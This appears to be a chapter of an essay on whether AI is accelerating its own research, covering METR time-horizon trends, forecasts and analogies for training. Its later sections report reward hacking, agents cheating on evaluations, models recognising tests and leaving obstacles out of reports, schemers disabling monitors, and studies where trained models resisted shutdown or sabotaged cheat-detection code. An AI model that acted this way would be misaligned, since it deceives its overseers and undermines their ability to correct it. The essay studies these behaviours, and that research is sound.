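AI companies now use AI for much of their own work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. An OpenAI chart shows that its median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August (Willison 2026).

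These figures measure how much the companies use AI, but not how much it speeds up their progress. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas, and a company can spend heavily on agents that help only slightly.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, though people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of development over the same period. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

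AI's share of the work can rise a lot while the pace of research changes only modestly, if AI has mostly taken over tasks that weren't holding research back. It may also be too early to see the effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI progress, like the one used for diseases. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger total of later improvements, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can start with very few cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1 if people keep adding money and chips.

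Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to work out which side of the line AI is on. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation goes like this:

1. Tripling the efficiency of AI software adds about 7 points to the index.
2. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if those 7 points also triple the research effort.
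3. Each point must therefore raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.
4. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's released models gained 16 points.
5. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 per cent a point.

They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Research also speeds up by a smaller factor than individual productivity, because it depends on computing power too.

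But the result is sensitive to r. If software efficiency improves tenfold each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. AI would then be above the threshold on Anthropic's survey but still below it on METR's. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones. According to a METR research note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

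The evidence about what AI can do in research is similarly mixed. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. METR gave an AI agent the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. The agent found the first improvements cheaply, but got almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. People's returns fell much more slowly, and each 1 per cent improvement cost them about $2,500. This was a single run, but the agent's result looks a lot like Thorstad's pond, where the easy fish are caught first.

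Speeding up NanoGPT suits an agent because the agent can time each run to see whether a change worked. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of research, and less with new designs that take a long and expensive training run to check. They therefore think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and making AI software efficient, but slowly at messier work that nobody can score quickly. They add that a narrow system might happen to find something more widely useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

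The critics' question about what the process would favour still applies when AI systems are designed deliberately. Engineers and their AI systems keep the changes that do well on a test, so successive systems improve on whatever the tests measure.

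## How far measured capability trends can be extended

Vinge predicted the singularity by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware. Forecasters can now measure progress more directly by comparing what AI systems could do in each year since 2019. Those abilities have grown steadily, but how far the trend can be extended depends on what produces it.

Extending a trend sometimes works even when its cause is unknown. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from records of earlier ones, without knowing that the Earth's shadow causes them. But a child who grows six centimetres a year between the ages of five and twelve won't be over three metres tall at forty, and you couldn't learn that from the child's growth chart up to twelve. To judge which case AI resembles, we need to know what the capability trend measures and what has kept it rising.

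### Measuring ability in human hours

Most AI tests can't support a long trend line, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers have to switch to a harder test with a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR got round this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR put easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them:

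1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50 per cent is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the point where it crosses 80.

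A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR hires to do the tasks don't know the project beforehand, so *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, reported. Those two points fix the whole curve:

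chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/137)^0.815)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes. The same curve gives very different horizons depending on how much reliability you ask for.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon on this curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The last row is only what the formula implies. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. METR's 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at high reliability to do the same.

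In January 2026, METR raised the number of its tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision (METR, 2026). The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
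| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. GPT-5's horizon is longer in this table than in the 2025 report because the tasks changed. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made some recent horizons up to 20 per cent too long.

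### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose an AI needs to manage tasks that take humans 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, before it can carry out a substantial project alone. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or just under seven doublings. How soon this happens depends on which past period's trend you extend.

| Doubling time | Years it comes from | Time for 6.97 doublings | Date, counting from April 2026 |
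|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 620 days | December 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 913 days | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | 1,365 days | December 2029 |

All three doubling times come from METR's January revision. Someone who uses 89 days assumes that the methods behind the recent speed-up will keep working. Someone who uses 196 days assumes that the speed-up of the last two years was temporary and that the older pace will return. The 131-day figure falls between the two only because of its start date. METR's old set of tasks gave 109 days for the period since 2024, so replacing some of the tasks moved the earliest projected date by about 140 days without any change in the models.

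METR's November 2026 update allows a rough check of these projections. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Astra came out in early September, about 155 days after the starting date in the table. Starting from 16 hours, the 89-day line gives a horizon of 53 hours at Astra's release, the 131-day line 36 hours and the 196-day line 28 hours. A 40-hour week fits the two faster lines best. But 16 hours was a minimum, and the new figure comes from a new set of tasks, so this comparison is too weak to rule out the slowest line.

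### How much the numbers can bear

METR's 2026 suite had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the suite as "nearly saturated". Nathan Witkin argues that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative group, and concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers.

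Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it in several ways that allowed for uncertain times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every case. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about 107 days at the fastest pace. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

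Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated this relationship from data and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, released in December 2024, had one of about 40, so models crossed this easy range in under two years. That may explain part of the apparent speed of progress since 2023, but it can't explain the growth since 2025, when the best models were already past this range.

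Measured time horizons also depend on how evaluators count cheating. An agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and METR's staff look for such runs and rescore them. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 long tasks, 4 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 50 per cent if those 4 count as successes, 30 per cent if they count as failures, and 37.5 per cent if they are left out. METR faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and called the resulting figures not robust. If better models also cheat more, the choice of how to count cheating affects the slope of the trend as well as its level.

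### Tasks with an answer key

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR says its agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but at very different levels. It expects time horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

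AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmark scores predict the same success rate on tasks 41 and 33 times as long.

Naam argues that progress on real work is also much slower than forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him with figures on research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to agents. To get the last two rows, we assume that the two groups of tasks last about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit a curve like METR's to them.

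| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Agents could sometimes finish much longer tasks than before, but the length of task they could finish reliably barely increased. This difference may help explain why people disagree about whether the same company is progressing quickly. The estimates are rough because they come from a curve through only two points, and they are especially uncertain for tasks much shorter than either. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also notes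 that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. At Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the organisation's own tasks, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

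*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress on checkable tasks stayed exponential. But METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America summarises the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

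This pattern fits how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that all of METR's tasks can be checked this way. Companies also compete for high time horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. These facts partly explain the trend, and they give more reason to extend it for coding than for choosing which research is worth doing.

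### An S-curve looks exponential at first

Few things grow exponentially forever. Many follow an S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The table compares a pure exponential with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 500 hours. Both pass through 16 hours today.

| Doublings from today | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
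| −4 | 1 hour | 1.03 hours |
| −2 | 4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 128 hours | 105 hours |
| 5 | 512 hours | 257 hours |
| 7 | 2,048 hours | 404 hours |

Up to today, the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 3 per cent, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon covers a thirteenfold range, so no analysis of past horizons could tell the curves apart. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That's a reasonable way to describe the past, but the absence of a visible ceiling is very weak evidence against one a few doublings away.

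Evidence about a ceiling has to come from the inputs that drive the growth. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reports that METR's Megan Kinniment thought the trend needed better hardware, better software and enough training data, and that a shortage of any of them could slow it. If research effort has to keep tripling every year, the pace that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, it must grow about 6.5-fold for the 620-day forecast to come true and about 61-fold for the 1,365-day forecast. The later forecast needs money and chips to keep growing for about twice as long, even though its later date makes it look more cautious.

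A trend can outlast many predictions of its end if people are willing to pay to sustain it, as chipmakers did with Moore's law for about half a century.

### Forecasts that were too low

People who extended these trends have so far underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, though sceptics have good reasons to distrust the trends. In early 2025, METR's best estimate was that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling every seven months. Starting from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that implied four hours by April 2026, when METR measured at least 16. Kinniment extrapolated the same trend and projected that AI would complete tasks that take people a month, or 167 working hours, by 2030. Starting from a working week in September 2026 and using the latest doubling time, AI would reach that length in spring 2027.

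Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even faster. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why they couldn't wait a year to update their international report on AI safety. In about ten months, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from 10 to 25 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from over 100 fields, it had risen from 5 to 25 per cent.

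FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, were meant to last longer. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under the foundation's standard conditions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model remembers.

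Scores on all of these tests must eventually level off, because no model can score more than 100 per cent. That plateau comes from the test and doesn't show that AI has reached its limit. Fast progress on a test also doesn't prove equally fast progress elsewhere, since Epoch AI's staff still found the top models unfit to replace an employee.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of this because it doesn't depend on any single test. GPT-4 scored about 126 points, o1 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and iXBT reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. The horizon would then double every 130 days at 14 points a year and every 111 days at 16.4, both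 within METR's range. Some agreement was inevitable because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested, but the index also shows no slowdown.

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. The same improvement is a straight line when measured in points and an exponential when measured in hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same increase in ability, the way each extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat. Without such a scale, "AI is improving exponentially" is a claim about a particular measurement. Forecasters can still ask when AI will be able to do a particular job, because that doesn't require a unit of general ability.

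The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's team had not expected AI to speed up AI research substantially.

METR spent more than two months with Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (1.9 times on Anthropic's index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.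 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

If the finding holds up, all three lines in the earlier table may be too slow, because they assume a constant doubling time and a process that speeds itself up would shorten it.

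### Grading AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It projects that each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the last, as AI takes over more of the research.

Readers in the LessWrong thread began grading the scenario that August. Its curve put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. One commenter didn't see how any model could close a gap that large within the year. The scenario also predicted a score of 85 per cent by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. The best model then scored about 75.

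The commenter was right about 2025. But Naam's version of METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so AI progress was only a few months behind the scenario, allowing for METR's change of tasks. The gap then widened. By November 2026 the scenario had AI completing tasks that take people months, while METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a week. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. He adds that its authors had warned of a gap between benchmark tasks and real work and have since updated their forecasts.

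*AI 2027* overestimated what AI could do alone, but it may have underestimated how much people could do with it. METR estimates that the pace of AI research at Anthropic has doubled, which Zvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. Researchers use these systems mainly as assistants, and an assistant can save a lot of time even if somebody has to check and redo part of its work. AI can therefore speed up research this much even if it can't be trusted with more than 16 minutes of real work on its own.

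### Ability without a motive

Even the fastest of these forecasts gives no information about what goals the AI would have, because METR, Epoch AI and the designers of mathematics tests all measure what a system can do when given a task. A system that finishes a year-long project because its owner asked would get the same score as one that finishes it while waiting for a chance to copy itself elsewhere.

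Measurements of models' behaviour don't rise or fall in step with their ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The more often a model recognises a test, the less we can infer from its good behaviour there about how it will act elsewhere.

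Longer time horizons are relevant to self-preservation because an agent that can manage a week of work is better able to plan how to avoid being switched off, as Russell's coffee robot does, than one that can manage only four minutes. Whether it would make such a plan depends on what its training rewarded.

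## Whether training resembles evolution, breeding or learning

Developers reward different things at different stages of training, so a model's motives, if it has any, could have several sources. People who try to predict those motives usually compare training to something more familiar, such as evolution, selective breeding or human learning, and each comparison leads to a different prediction.

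### What each stage of training selects

A language model starts out as billions of random numbers, its parameters. Turning them into a useful assistant takes four steps:

1. The model reads an enormous amount of human text and guesses each next word. An algorithm called gradient descent works out how much each parameter contributed to the errors and changes it slightly to reduce them.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.
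3. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing software, and a program checks the results. Gradient descent makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.
4. Developers compare finished versions, release some and drop the rest.

The first stage of training selects parameters that predict text well. The model can't gain anything by planning at this stage, because its guesses don't affect what it reads next. Heylighen points out that human feedback couldn't replace this stage, because people would have to judge far too many answers to teach a model everything it learns from text.

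The second step selects whole answers. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the second model usually estimates the chance that a person prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Suppose people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time. Flattery then adds about 0.4 points to an answer's score, so training favours flattering answers. Selection for pleasing people can therefore produce the sycophancy that worries Heylighen.

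The third step selects sequences of actions, including some that nobody looked at. Suppose a model cheats on a task with probability *p* and otherwise works honestly. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update changes the log-odds of cheating, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for cheating − average reward for honest work)

If cheating always passes the tests and honest work passes 60 per cent of the time, the model gradually learns to cheat more often. Training increases cheating about 25 times faster if the model already cheats half the time than if it cheats one time in a hundred, and not at all if it never cheats. Reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally, and at first most of that behaviour comes from human text.

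Only the fourth step selects whole models. It is also the only step where success means staying in use, though developers could add third-step tasks that reward an agent for keeping itself running.

### What contraception shows about evolution

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, compare training to human evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured whatever got more copies of an animal's genes into later generations. Over hundreds of millions of years, it produced animals that liked sex and sweet food and cared for their young, because these traits usually led to more copies, but it never produced an animal that wanted to copy its genes. Since the invention of contraception, many people have sex often but have few or no children.

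In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines people who care only about passing on their genes. They would never have sex with birth control, and would give up candy as soon as it harmed their chances of reproducing. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they became a drain on the family, and then kill themselves. Real people know what selection favoured and mostly don't care. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its developers wanted and still want something else.

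*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's account of how gradient descent, in training an AI to be a helpful assistant, might happen to produce bits of "mental machinery" that steer the AI towards cheerful replies from users and away from angry ones. At first the AI can only get cheerful replies by being helpful. A more capable AI might find a stranger source of whatever that machinery responds to, as people with a taste for ripe fruit invented ice cream. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what you want in training might not do what you want at all once it is smarter.

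One reply is that evolution did rather well at producing humans who reproduce. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes in the world. If intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find traces of earlier ones that died out. But humans are the only species to have invented the contraceptive pill, and they did so less than a century ago. More than half of all countries already have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration.

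A better reply is that people still have most of the desires that selection favoured directly. They want sex, many want children, and they usually try hard to protect their children. They also limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Selection for a trait usually produces that trait, but may not produce any concern for the distant result that made the trait useful.

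This makes the contraception argument less mysterious but only slightly less worrying. Developers directly reward answers that people like and programs that pass tests, so they can expect models that are good at producing both, even though these aren't quite what developers want.

### The reply from learning within a lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with evolution fails because natural selection acts on genes, not on what people learn. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In that time, selection only slightly changes which genes are common. When people die, what they learned is lost unless they passed it on to others.

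His *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* matches up the parts of the two processes:

| Level | In a person | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genes | Training code |
| Stores what the learner picks up | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Firing neurons | Activity in the network as it runs |

Natural selection acts mostly on the top row, while gradient descent acts directly on the middle one. A hunter on the savanna and a modern person on the pill are therefore separate learners who grew up in different environments, so we'd expect them to differ. To know whether an AI will behave the same way after release, we need examples of a single trained system that moves to new conditions.

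Pope explains the desire for ice cream in the same terms. Genes produce a circuit that rewards eating sugar and fat. When someone eats ice cream, the circuit fires and the person wants more. His lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits this isn't easy, partly because developers often use learned reward functions, like the second model in the list above, and don't know the exact details of those functions.

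Pope also argues that selection could not make our ancestors value the spread of their genes, because they had no concept of it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off. A language model learns from a great deal of text about what people value, so later training can build on a concept the model already has, which is an advantage over evolution. But the model also learns from a great deal of text about exams, graders and how to fool them, and later training could build on those concepts instead.

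Pope goes too far when he says that nobody should use evolution to forecast AI development, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that by this standard we would have to reject almost every historical comparison. Evolution is still a case in which a long search for one thing produced minds that want other things, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

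The comparison with learning within a lifetime also gives some reason for worry. Punishing a child for lying sometimes teaches the child to lie more skilfully. Pope claims only that human learning is a better guide than evolution, which he considers an extremely poor one.

Pope's reply also depends on developers continuing to do most of the work of shaping the AI. He says they would have to build a learner inside the AI, let it do about a billion times as much learning as the training does, and leave it unsupervised to repeat evolution's results. The chatbots of 2023 were very different from this. An agent that works for days and writes notes to itself is somewhat closer, although its parameters stay fixed while it works. Pope is more worried about AI that keeps refining its own training data, because the feedback could gradually lead it away from human values.

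Pope and Yudkowsky agree that a system doesn't automatically come to want whatever its training measures. Pope says that language models predict text without wanting to predict it well. Human brains also learn to predict what they are about to see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make this easier. He later added that people might come to dislike surroundings that are hard to predict. But Pope expects a system to want something close to the behaviour that earned rewards, while Yudkowsky expects it to want something much stranger.

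### Breeding for behaviour

Another answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection, as *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes. Like Boudry's comparison of the whole AI industry to domestication, this analogy suggests that developers who know what they want can usually get it.

The best-known breeding experiment for temperament gives this view some support. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for how they reacted to people. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him, reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the staff, and that this rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth. The breeders could select only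 for behaviour, but they seem to have produced foxes that like people.

Breeding is much less precise than gradient descent. Someone who picks the best of eight versions of a model makes only one choice, while each gradient descent update can adjust billions of parameters. The comparison with breeding therefore fits the fourth step of training much better than the others. A fox's behaviour is also better evidence of how it feels than an AI's is, because an AI might study the selection rules and fake tameness, which a fox can't do.

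### Why a good score doesn't reveal a motive

Suppose a model gets a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It might want to write working code, to get the score itself, or to be deployed, which it expects good scores to help with. The table shows what each kind of model would do if it understood its situation and acted only on that motive.

| Situation | Wants working code | Wants the score | Wants to be deployed |
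|---|---|---|---|
| The tests catch every mistake | Writes working code | Writes working code | Writes working code |
| The tests have a flaw that nobody has noticed | Writes working code | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw if this improves its chances |
| The tests have a flaw, and developers drop any version they catch using it | Writes working code | Exploits the flaw if it still scores | Writes working code |
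| A customer is using it and there is no score | Writes working code | Has no particular reason to | Does whatever it wanted deployment for |

In the first row, all three motives earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. In the second row, honest work sometimes fails where cheating would pass, so training weakens the motive that developers wanted. Exploiting a scoring flaw like this is called *reward hacking*. Heylighen compares it to teachers who raise exam results by teaching to the test.

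Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same rewards. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed the "behavioral selection model" as a way to think about which motives survive. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes its basic question: which patterns of thought lead to actions in training that help those same patterns influence the AI after deployment? It suggests three kinds that would do well:

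- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after deployment, for its own sake.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal and want deployment because it would give them power to pursue it.
- Kludges are collections of habits that happened to earn rewards, such as flattering users or writing a test's expected answers straight into the program.

If there is one best way to behave in training, a schemer, a reward-seeker and a kludge will all behave that way, but they could differ enormously afterwards. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it. A capable reward-seeker might invent new ways to get its reward, including manipulating people. A kludge probably wouldn't carry out a plan unlike anything it had practised. Cheating on a test fits all three, so people who catch a model cheating learn less than they might think about which kind it is.

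This partly answers critics who ask what would select for a drive in AI. A wish to survive can persist even if training doesn't favour the wish itself, as long as training rewards behaviour that the wish would also produce and so doesn't select against it. But the model would still have to get the wish from somewhere. Compared with a model that simply does the task, a schemer may also be at a small disadvantage because it has to put effort into working out when to behave.

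The behavioral selection model leaves out at least one possible source of motives. An AI might think about its own values and revise them, and the follow-up post says this "might be the dominant cause" of what AIs end up wanting. The post also predicts that AIs will influence each other's motives after deployment, much as people do through culture, once they have better memory and can work coherently for long periods. If so, even a perfect account of training wouldn't be enough to predict what AIs want.

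### What models learn from rewarded cheating

Researchers can't infer a model's motives from its score, but they can teach it one bad habit and see what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class, the malicious answers disappeared, since writing the code no longer suggested bad intentions.

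*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, examines whether cheating on tests has a similar effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples of programs that passed tests by changing them, skipping them or writing in the expected answers. They also studied a version of the smaller model o3-mini that had learned to cheat by itself during reinforcement learning, and compared it with a baseline that almost never tried to cheat. They used three sets of questions to measure how often the models deceived people. As training went on, the cheating o3-mini became more deceptive about its use of tools, while the baseline became less so.

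In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a text with the words that a crude grader rewarded, and trained GPT-4.1 on them. The model then sometimes tried to avoid being shut down, and sometimes wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator. None of the examples rewarded it for surviving. This counts against the view that a drive to survive requires a history in which survivors did better, at least if "drive" includes behaviour like this.

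The most realistic of these experiments used coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues describe it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025):

1. They gave a partly trained model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests.
2. They trained it on tasks where those methods worked, and it learned to use them. One method was to end the program early with a signal that meant success.
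3. They asked it to help with other work, including code for detecting models that cheat. It tried to sabotage that code 12 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As in the security class experiment, the model seems to have learned less from the act itself than from what the act implied about whoever did it.

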